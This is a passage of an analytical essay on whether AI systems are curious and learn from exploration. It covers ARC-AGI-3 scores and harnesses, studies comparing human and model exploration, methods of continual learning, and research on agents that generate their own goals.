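The last row is the most relevant to curiosity. In one level, the player's energy runs down and each refuelling station works only once. Without the automatic stop, the model treated the stations as reusable. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. The coding agents that found a planted answer and ignored it behaved similarly. Noticing the unexpected is a large part of curiosity, and this system relied on the harness to detect it.

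OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on the 55 hidden games reserved for commercial models. ARC Prize tested the model with its standard harness and with a second one, the provider adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended.

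| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning helped a good deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. This would be expected if Astra spent much of its effort with the standard harness working out things it had already worked out. More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves.

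ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure presumably comes from the runs with the adapter, since an agent that beat the median on nearly every level would score far more than 62.7%. Astra tended to reduce each game to a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of where things were.

People are still much cheaper. The best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation's human testers cost roughly $13 to $21 per game, at about nine games per session. The scoring formula counts only moves, so this difference doesn't affect the score.

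GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score exactly 100% in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The foundation published the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also depended on an adapter, and that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without, the largest gap among the three models Faisal mentions.

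Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The winning entries can all run offline, so they could not use the leading commercial models. At a mid-year milestone, one of Tufa's entries used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run on a local computer. ARC Prize notes that the team kept its harness simple and found that hand-made tools lowered the score. That entry also deleted its oldest messages during play, as the foundation's own harness did, so losing the record of early moves does not always prevent a good score.

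### Whether the credit belongs to the model or the harness

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes a sceptical view of Astra's September result. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than the same model scored in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. TNW also points out that the comparison most people saw, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, was unfair because only Astra had the adapter. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

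That is still a very large improvement in about two months. Both models used the same harness, so the model clearly accounts for much of the gain.

How to divide the rest depends on what a harness contributes. The foundation originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because they can contain a lot of human ingenuity. It cited a Duke University harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had developed it on three public games, and what they built in evidently suited some games and not others.

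The adapter contains no advice about games. It lets the model keep its own thoughts, using features that any developer can switch on. If a psychologist took away a person's notes and memories after every move, the score wouldn't reflect the person's true ability. I would therefore give more weight to the adapter scores when judging whether AI can learn from exploration. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, which was its purpose. TNW reports that the foundation will publish both scores from now on.

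Schema is a harder case because it tells the model to write a program, test it and stop when a prediction fails. But this advice is general enough to suit a scientist in any field, and it also helps on other tests. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use that ability. Their results fit that conclusion, but a person would notice that a refuelling station is empty without the help of separate software.

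OpenAI's changes to its launch figures made the argument more heated. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five published metrics. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had its score on a mathematics test lowered by nearly ten points, and about half of that was later restored. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. But some of the changes favoured Anthropic, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

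The ARC-AGI-3 figure also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to more than 99.9% in the live post. This change looks fairly innocent. The foundation measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the better run. The 1.3-point difference matters little here, and the foundation's results don't depend on OpenAI's post.

### Whether it was a sign of general intelligence

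OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The company also declared an "AGI era", a claim associated with its co-founder Greg Brockman. But the foundation that built the test said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The foundation had given notice of what may look like another case of moving the goalposts. In April, when the best score was 0.50%, it wrote that it was measuring a gap between AI and people which was "definitionally a moving target", and that new versions would be necessary as AI improved. It is already working on a successor to the test. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Success at these games would not be enough to show that a system meets that definition, because they test only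 one kind of skill, though failure would show that it doesn't.

Gary Marcus responded on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but challenged Brockman's claims about AGI. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that Astra builds them. For him, the key question is how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to perform best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

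The games are themselves a verifiable domain, though Marcus doesn't say so explicitly, because a program decides when a player has won a level. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them by reinforcement learning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but it doesn't prevent extensive practice on similar games. If Astra had such practice, its score would be weaker evidence of how it copes with something truly new.

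Even so, the strong form of premise 3, that AI does not learn from exploration, no longer holds. An agent that starts a hidden game without knowing its rules and wins in fewer moves than most people has learned something by exploring. Practice on other games might explain why it is good at this, but it still has to learn the new game's rules by playing.

The result is also compatible with the finding that models choose worse tests than people when evidence is noisy. In the bandit experiments, one button press revealed little. In these games, Liu and colleagues note, a player can work out many rules from local changes visible on the screen. One click on a green support shows what clicking does. Experiments in real laboratories are usually more like the bandit experiments, in that a single trial reveals little.

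### How people and models explore

Scores don't show how a player solved a game. A player who keeps pushing the same block may be running an experiment, carrying out a plan or persisting in a mistake. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues therefore published a study in which people thought aloud while playing the public games. If a player fell silent for about ten seconds, an on-screen message reminded them to keep talking. The researchers compared 144 successful runs by 64 people, with nearly 137,000 actions, to 250 published runs by AI models, 150 of which used some kind of harness.

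A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted most of the actions and remarks into types, and the researchers checked samples of its work. In one sample, 97 of its 100 judgements about when a player had understood a rule were correct. People and successful models used similar shares of their actions to find things out (37.5% and 42.4%, respectively), including actions that also served a goal. The table breaks down these actions.

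| Reason for seeking information | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| A mixture of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

The first row covers the behaviour most people would call curious. One player, for example, said they didn't know what some purple objects were and clicked on them to find out. Models seem to do this much less often and to prefer having a theory first. But the difference may be smaller than it looks, because more than a third of the models' information-seeking fell into the mixed category. If most of those cases included some exploring without a hypothesis, the gap would disappear. People also don't say everything they think, so they may have had a theory in mind during some of the clicking that looked aimless.

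People and models also described what they learned differently. Half of the human runs included a rough, qualitative account of a rule, compared with 14.3% of the 119 successful model runs in this part of the study. A person might say that an enemy follows the player's path, and then lure it away without knowing exactly how far behind it stays. One model recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row numbers and worked out that a round trip took eight moves. The harness probably accounts for some of this difference. One harness, Schema, requires the model to write its theory as a program, which needs exact numbers. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests should be too complicated for such exact modelling, which would force models to rely on rough ideas as people do.

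The two groups were much alike in other ways. People compared a game with something familiar in 25.7% of runs, and models did so in 21.8%. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe from the *Mario* games and dropped the idea when it didn't work. People corrected 11 of their 15 recorded mistakes about the rules (73%), and models corrected 451 of 593 (76%). Models may have more recorded mistakes only because they write down far more definite claims.

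Models seemed to recognise rules faster, taking an average of 24.4 actions after a rule first took effect, compared with 90.8 for people. This comparison is unfair to the people because the researchers had told them to prioritise explaining their thoughts over finishing quickly. The study also left out games that people failed to finish, so it describes successful explorers rather than typical ones.

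### Discovering a goal and choosing one

The designer of each game decided in advance what counts as winning and wrote it into the program. The agent has to discover that goal, as a new employee does by watching what the boss praises. This can be difficult, and Liu and colleagues recorded 83 occasions in successful model runs when the model had not yet determined the aim of a level. The foundation's description of goal-setting, which refers to an agent's "own intrinsic drive" and to identifying "interesting or desirable future states", sounds close to what sceptics say AI lacks, but the games do not require an agent to choose its own goal.

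The test also does not establish that a model would explore unprompted. The foundation's standard instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." A model that explores after reading this has shown that it can explore, but it may only be following instructions. The scoring also discourages curiosity beyond the task. A player who delayed winning a level to find out what the other objects did would score lower than one who went straight for the exit.

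## Whether what is learned lasts

After GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, it has to work them out again if it plays the same game in a new session. Playing doesn't change its weights, and everything it discovered was in a context window that no longer exists. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new long-term memories.

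Continual learning means learning from experience after the main training has ended, and retaining what was learned. An agent without it might still be curious, but would make a poor long-term employee. Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI assistant for 200 working days and has habits that nobody has written down. Invoices from one supplier go to the warehouse manager before accounts. Some complaints need a phone call instead of an email, and experienced staff can tell which but can't explain how. On day 120, a new head of accounts reverses the invoice rule. A new employee would probably learn the rule in a week, get good at judging complaints over several months, and adjust to the change in a day or two.

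### A longer context window

The simplest remedy is to keep the session going. Until the context window is full, the assistant can look back at everything since day 1. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens can hold at most half an hour of computer work in the form of screenshots. At that rate, 200 eight-hour days would take 3.2 billion tokens. Text is much more compact: an assistant that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day needs only 10 million for the same 200 days, though a window of one million would still be full by day 20.

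A longer context window mainly requires more memory. For each token in the window, the model stores intermediate results that it reuses to write each new token. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, these take about 0.33 megabytes per token, so 10 million tokens would need 3.3 terabytes, the memory of about 40 high-end chips of that time. Newer designs need less. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that longer contexts are an engineering problem, not a research problem. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people find models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they let customers use.

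### Notes and memory files

Before a session ends, or when the context window is nearly full, the harness can have the model write notes on what seems worth keeping. At the next session, the harness puts the relevant notes back into the window. This takes little compute, and people can read and correct the notes. But the model loses whatever it didn't record or couldn't put into words. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement they had made together because its summary left out the reason for it.

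*Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much notes help on tasks that, like the wholesaler's, depend on knowledge the model lacks. The model, Mistral Large, kept the same weights throughout.

| Notes available | Success rate on one try | Solutions it kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | – |
| From its own experience | 10.3% | 88% |
| From instruction | 17.0% | 65% |
| Built by a Claude Sonnet model | 28.9% | – |

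Instruction helped more than experience, but the solutions it led to were less likely to last. The size of that difference is very uncertain. In the last row, the same model did much better with another model's notes, which suggests that poor note-taking was a large part of the problem. It still failed about seven times in ten with those notes.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same role. In one task, the agent lists the bug fixes that affect an old processor, then needs that list for later assignments, the last of which is a notice to customers. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could keep notes throughout all 120 tasks. An agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next and, in one version, got a hint and a second try if it failed.

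Claude Opus 5 did best in that version, passing 47.7% of the assignments and finishing 23.3% of the tasks, at a total cost of about $720. The test left out the strongest models of late 2026. The low completion rate doesn't show that it failed to learn, because an agent that passes three-quarters of its assignments will get through five in a row only 24% of the time. Claude Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments, and 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later ones it reached. The marking was also strict, because an assignment had about 27 requirements on average and missing one meant failing. A bigger weakness is that the researchers did not run the same agents with their notes erased between tasks, a comparison they recommend, so we can't tell from the scores how much the notes helped.

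### Catastrophic forgetting

The alternative is to change the weights. But a network uses the same weights for many things, and training on new material adjusts them only to reduce error on that material. Researchers have known since 1989 that this can wipe out earlier learning, which they call catastrophic forgetting.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to models with about 1.3 billion weights. They then measured how much the models' scores fell on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions.

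| What training could change | Fall in score on the other questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) | 71% |
| A few hundred slots in a large memory | 11% |

The model in the last row had a layer with a million memory slots, and it used only a few of them for each token. For each new fact, training changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores on this formula:

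score(i) = [ c(i) / Σ_j c(j) ] · ln[ (N + 1) / (n(i) + 1) ]

Here c(i) is how often the model uses slot i when it reads the new fact, N is the number of samples of ordinary text (1,000), and n(i) is how many of those samples also use the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the slot use on the new fact. If 900 of the ordinary samples also use the first slot and only nine use the second, the first scores 0.001 and the second scores 0.046. Training therefore changes the second slot, which little else depends on.

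The model learned the new facts at least as well this way. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, got a less favourable result with a smaller model. The method raised the model's score on a medical exam by 2.5 percentage points with almost no forgetting, but LoRA and full finetuning raised it more. The method may therefore reduce forgetting partly because the model learns less.

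### Training during use

An agent can train while it works by attempting a task, getting feedback and changing its weights before it continues. For example, at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof made up variations of a hard problem and trained on them until it could solve the original, which took up to three days. Some systems undo the weight changes after each input, so what they learn doesn't carry over to the next one.

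The wholesaler also can't easily use standard reinforcement learning, which usually compares several attempts at the same problem, because it can't have a customer repeat a complaint for each attempt. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for situations that happen only once. The system stores each attempt and reuses it in later rounds of training, which run separately from the agent's work. On an adversarial task, this helped more with later situations than in-context learning did, and the agent forgot less. The result is promising, but it comes from only one task.

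Training an assistant during use requires computing power for as long as it works, and a separate set of changed weights for each company. It also makes safety testing harder, because the model in use is no longer the one the developer tested before release.

### Periodic retraining

A company could instead save its sessions with the model and retrain the model on them, for example once a month. Developers can then test each new version before anyone relies on it, but the model's weights don't change between rounds of training. Mixing in old training material reduces forgetting, though the amount of old material grows with every round.

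One of the strongest results of 2026 turns in-context learning into lasting learning. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave a model each question together with an expert's answer. On a test of using software tools, this raised its success rate from 42% to 100%. This better-informed version then served as a teacher for the same model without the expert's answers. The student wrote its own responses, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

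L(θ) = D_KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

where x is the question, c is the expert's answer, π_θ is the student and π is the teacher. D_KL measures how far apart their probabilities are. The teacher stays fairly close to the original model, so the student can learn from it without changing much else.

With self-distillation, a single model learned tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. With ordinary training on the expert's answers, it lost each skill as it learned the next. In another test, a model learned about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It got 89% of the questions fully right after self-distillation, compared with 80% after ordinary training. But a model without this extra training that could look up the right article got 91%, so for plain facts, looking them up may work just as well. Self-distillation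 also took about four times as long as ordinary training, and it did worse on a model with 3 billion weights because that model was too weak at in-context learning to teach itself well.

Replacing old knowledge is a different problem from adding to it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Only one, a variant of self-distillation that used the model's previous version as the teacher, finished a series of three unrelated subjects at or above its starting score in all of them. But when the same method was used to teach the model monthly changes to Wikipedia, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights alone, learned the changed facts best, though its score on unchanged facts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. A form of reinforcement learning made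 smaller gains without lowering the score on unchanged facts, but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise.

The wholesaler could therefore find that the method that best protects the assistant's skills makes the change on day 120 harder to learn.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think experience should become the main source of AI's abilities. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human text that could improve a strong model, and that this text can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent can keep producing new data by acting, and the data improve as the agent does. For example, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated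 a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the world in the same way, over years instead of in short conversations. The rewards would be measured results, such as a student's exam marks, rather than a person's opinion of an answer. In a footnote, they allow this learning to happen in the context window as well as in the weights. They therefore object to sessions from which nothing carries over, not to fixed weights as such.

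The gains from practice against a checker support part of this argument. But that practice normally ends before release, so great skill at proofs doesn't seem to require a lifelong stream of experience. A job also supplies far less practice. The wholesaler could reward the assistant when a customer doesn't complain again, but at five complaints a day it would have 1,000 cases after 200 days, and AlphaProof had a hundred thousand times as many proofs.

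Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that an agent's knowledge will always need updating because the world is so much more complex than the agent. The invoice rule is a small example, since no earlier training could have included it. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", which is more optimistic than the experiments so far justify.

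### Whether context and notes are enough

In an essay on AI models as workers, Patel describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to use them for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models were "5/10" at these jobs and did not improve with feedback as a human editor would, so Patel still hired people. Patel compares writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No beginner could play from the instructions, however good they became. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that continual learning is a major bottleneck.

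The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference is one of degree. Greenblatt guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Models need more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but they are improving in both respects. Greenblatt also thought that simple retraining would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks.

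Amodei defended the opposing view in the February interview. He said broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". His main evidence was programming, where a new employee might need six months to understand a company's code but a model can read it into its context window. He said that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code, and that customers rarely complain that Claude Code is unfamiliar with their code. This is a company's account of its own product, and Amodei was not certain. He described in-context learning as "a little weaker and a little short term" compared with learning on the job, and said Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

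Patel answered that code is an unusually complete written record, which most jobs lack. The objection is good, but an assistant that reads every email has a record of what people did, even if nobody wrote down why. Amodei's approach could therefore work for habits that leave enough traces. The table applies this to the wholesaler. Its entries are judgements, because none of these experiments tested such a case.

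| Method | Invoice rule | Judging complaints | Change on day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | Yes | Possibly, from past cases | Yes, if the model follows the newer message |
| Notes | Yes | Only the part that staff or the model can put into words | Yes, if the model corrects the old note |
| Training during use | Probably | Possibly, but with few examples | Possibly, at some risk to other knowledge |
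| Periodic retraining | After the next round | Probably the best chance | Late, and the old rule may persist |

An assistant would learn most like a new employee if it kept notes on rules and changes and was retrained to improve its judgement. It could adjust to the new head of accounts within a day. Its judgement of complaints would improve mostly after each round of retraining, and only if the records showed which calls had been worth making.

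## Whether AI systems have goals of their own

The wholesaler's assistant could become very good at its job without deciding what the job should be. According to premise 3, every AI system pursues only what somebody has told it to pursue. To test that claim, we need to distinguish four things that people call goals.

An assigned goal comes from somebody else, such as a user or an employer. A subgoal is a goal an agent pursues because it helps with another. An inferred goal is unstated, so the agent has to work it out from its surroundings, as players of the ARC-AGI-3 games did. A self-chosen goal is one that neither a user nor the environment has set, and that isn't merely a subgoal of one they did set.

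| | Assigned | Subgoal | Inferred | Self-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Checkmate the opponent | Win a rook | None | None |
| Coding agent | Fix the bug a user reported | Write a test that reproduces the bug | Match the project's style, which nobody mentioned | Rarely any |
| Child at play | Put the toys away by six | Fetch a stool to reach the top of the tower | Work out how to win a game that older children are playing | Build a tower taller than the dog |
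| Scientist on a grant | Measure what the grant promised | Recalibrate the detector | Work out what kind of result the field respects | Follow up an odd reading that has nothing to do with the grant |

Subgoals can look self-chosen because the agent often thinks of them without help. Removing the larger goal can help show whether they are. A coding agent has no reason to finish its test once the user says a colleague has fixed the bug, but a child may keep building a tower after everyone has left the room. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Patel, Sutton explains how a chess program acquires a subgoal. Taking a piece raises the program's estimate of its chance of winning, and that rise reinforces the move. Sutton also admires how AlphaZero sacrifices pieces for a better position. AlphaZero gives up the subgoal whenever it conflicts with winning.

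A goal can be partly self-chosen and partly assigned. Scientists often propose the topics of their own grants, but the contract then obliges them to pursue those topics. Similarly, a parent who tells a child to "go and play" has assigned an activity, but not the tower the child decides to build. Most experiments on AI and goals are mixed in this way, because somebody has to start the program and tell it something.

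### Sutton's argument that language models have no goals

Sutton goes further than premise 3 and argues that language models have no goals at all. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so by this definition a system without goals isn't intelligent. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." The text a model learns from is already written, so even a good prediction has no effect on what comes next. In Sutton's view, an action can be right or wrong only if it has consequences that the agent is trying to bring about.

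This is a fair description of the first stage of training. Patel suggested that even this stage resembles reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, since the network guesses a token, sees the real one and adjusts. But the comparison doesn't answer the objection, because the guess has no influence on the text. Patel later tried to restate Sutton's position at its strongest in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), and treated imitation as a complement to reinforcement learning.

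Later training is a better answer to Sutton's claim about goals. In reinforcement learning, the model's tokens determine whether a program runs or a proof is valid, and the reward depends on that outcome. One reader made this point in the comments on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a blog post that calls the claim absurd. Patel also raised it in the interview, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that in mathematics models "can have a goal to find the proof", and that people have in some way given them that goal.

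Sutton still holds that mathematics is a special case, because its rules are known in advance, while those of the physical world have to be learned. In the later interview published by Sequoia Capital, he went further and said that the field has no examples of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Khurram Javed, his co-founder, immediately narrowed this to the claim that no system does so with abstractions it has discovered by itself. Sutton's broader claim is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves in board games and Atari games and planned with those predictions. The Schema harness also had language models write down a game's rules and use those rules to search for plans. Both claims are about what the systems know, and an agent can have a goal even if it is bad at predicting what will achieve it.

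Rewarding an outcome may not give a model that outcome as a goal. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but habits could produce that behaviour without anything in the network representing the outcome. Psychologists usually require more than habit before they call something a goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition of a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that the organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. A practical sign of commitment is that the agent tries another method for the same end when its first method fails. Models that abandon one line of proof and start another meet that test, at least within a single session.

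Another reply is that human goals, like human curiosity, came from a process nobody chose. Colas and colleagues note that natural selection was not directed at any particular skill. Sutton has little reason to object, having called the reward function "arbitrary", with examples such as winning for a chess program and perhaps something to do with nuts for a squirrel. Sutton would like to add a reward for understanding the environment better, but does not ask that agents choose their own rewards. An agent that pursued an assigned reward for its whole life would satisfy Sutton completely. Sutton's argument therefore gives little support to premise 3, although sceptics may be tempted to cite it. Another reader of the blog post similarly commented that an intelligent servant is quite conceivable.

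The comparison with evolution leaves out how people form specific goals. Natural selection gave people general drives, such as hunger and a wish for approval, and people turn these into specific goals that no ancestor had, like completing a stamp collection. The AI equivalent would be an agent that forms its own specific goals from a general drive its developers gave it.

### Agents that generate and rank goals

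Researchers have built such agents for years, mostly in small simulated worlds. They call them autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Colas and colleagues define a goal for these agents as a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact description of the goal, and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm, z_g might be a position on the table, and R_g might be 1 when a block is within a centimetre of that position and 0 otherwise. In ordinary reinforcement learning the programmer picks the goal and supplies the reward. An autotelic agent repeats this loop:

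1. It observes its situation and picks a goal.
2. It tries to reach the goal and records what happened.
3. It relabels some failures. If the arm was meant to put a block on a shelf and knocked it to the floor, the attempt still counts as a success at putting a block on the floor.
4. It calculates its own rewards and adjusts its behaviour.
5. It updates its preferences among goals, and in more advanced versions its way of describing them.

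The agent also needs a way to rank goals, since some are trivial and others impossible. Some designs favour goals of intermediate difficulty, and some favour goals unlike those the agent has already tried. Others use learning progress, measured here by success at a goal instead of by prediction. One formula in the survey multiplies progress by the room left for improvement:

v = (1 − SR) × LP

SR is the agent's current success rate and LP is the size of the recent change in it, in either direction. The numbers below are invented.

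| Goal | Earlier success | Current success | LP | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a block | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Push a block to a mark | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Stack two blocks | 5% | 15% | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| Open a drawer | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| Make a tossed coin land heads | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Stacking ranks slightly above pushing, even though the agent is improving at it only half as fast. The agent gives the drawer some attention because it is forgetting how to open it. An agent that preferred intermediate difficulty would choose the coin, which it can never learn to control. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result of choosing goals well as a self-made curriculum that runs from easy goals to harder ones until the agent has mastered every skill it can.

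*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) was inspired by the way infants seem to invent tasks and get bored once they have solved them. The algorithm searches for a new task and a change to the problem-solver at the same time. It accepts the pair only if the old solver fails at the task, and the changed solver succeeds and can still do everything the old one could. Suppose the solver can add and subtract single digits. PowerPlay rejects the task "3 + 4" because the old solver can already do it. It also rejects a change that lets the solver add two-digit numbers but ruins its subtraction. It accepts a change that adds the new skill and keeps the old ones, then starts the search again.

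PowerPlay takes the first pair that passes, which tends to be the simplest. Doing an old task much faster also counts as a new task, so the system sometimes improves a skill instead of adding one. It could in principle keep inventing trivial tasks, but Schmidhuber expects it to run out of them, because a solver of limited size has to reuse its code and so becomes able to do many easy tasks it never practised. The greater weakness is that always looking for the easiest task may delay hard and valuable ones for a long time. Schmidhuber also concedes that self-invented tasks may not help the system solve the tasks people care about, and could even slow it down. The causal version of premise 2 therefore remains unproved even for the kind of agent that should support it.

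These agents choose their goals from a range that a programmer defined. Most of the systems in the survey can pick only goals that resemble outcomes they have already seen, such as other positions for the same block. One exception, IMAGINE, describes goals in words and recombines the words to form new goals. If it knew "grow a blue plant" and "grasp a red animal", it might try to grow a red animal. Some of the goals it invents will be impossible, as children's goals often are.

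Whether an AI system's goals are self-chosen depends on what counts as part of the agent. DeepMind's Agent57, which plays Atari games, has a mechanism that decides before each episode how much weight to give to exploring and how much to the game's score. Its designers described this as adjusting the reward and never mentioned goals. Colas and colleagues observe that counting the mechanism as part of the agent makes Agent57 autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals.

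### Asking a language model what to try next

Language models can describe almost any goal, so an agent that uses one need not choose from a list written by its programmers. Voyager, the Minecraft agent that saves its skills as reusable code, prompts GPT-4 for its next task. The prompt lists what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 then generates a task, such as making a stone pickaxe. A second GPT-4 prompt produces the code, and a third checks whether the task succeeded. When Voyager's designers replaced GPT-4's suggestions with a random order of tasks, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item. However, the designers had given GPT-4 the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

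An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress can keep making progress on pointless ones. For example, collecting seven logs is a new skill for an agent that has only collected six. OMNI, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, therefore uses learning progress to find tasks the agent can learn and a language model to pick out the interesting ones, given what the agent can already do. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses a language model to write the code for new environments.

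Both systems rely on the assumption that a language model has learned people's sense of what is worth trying from the text they wrote. That seems plausible for Minecraft, since players have written a great deal about it. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that nobody had tested the assumption by directly comparing people and models as they chose goals over time.

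### The potion experiment

In the experiment, each player acted as an alchemist's apprentice. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions to brew and then picked ingredients in order. Players learned only whether the potion had worked. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and some recipes contained clues to others. A random guess had a 1 in 12 chance of being right for a two-ingredient potion and a 1 in 24 chance for a four-ingredient one.

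After a short practice with assigned potions, players had 144 turns to brew whatever they liked. They then took a test on all six recipes and on two new potions whose recipes they could work out from the others. Because the test was a surprise and the 175 human participants received nothing extra for learning recipes, any effort to learn was largely their own idea. Molinaro and colleagues ran each of five models 50 times on a text version. One was Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people.

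They measured the variety of a player's choices by entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i

where p_i is the share of turns spent on potion i. A player who divided the turns equally among the six potions would score 1.79, and one who always brewed the same potion would score 0. Choosing one potion 140 times and another four times gives about 0.13.

| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
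|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during free choice | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct on the test of six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Correct on the two new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Repeated the previous potion | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
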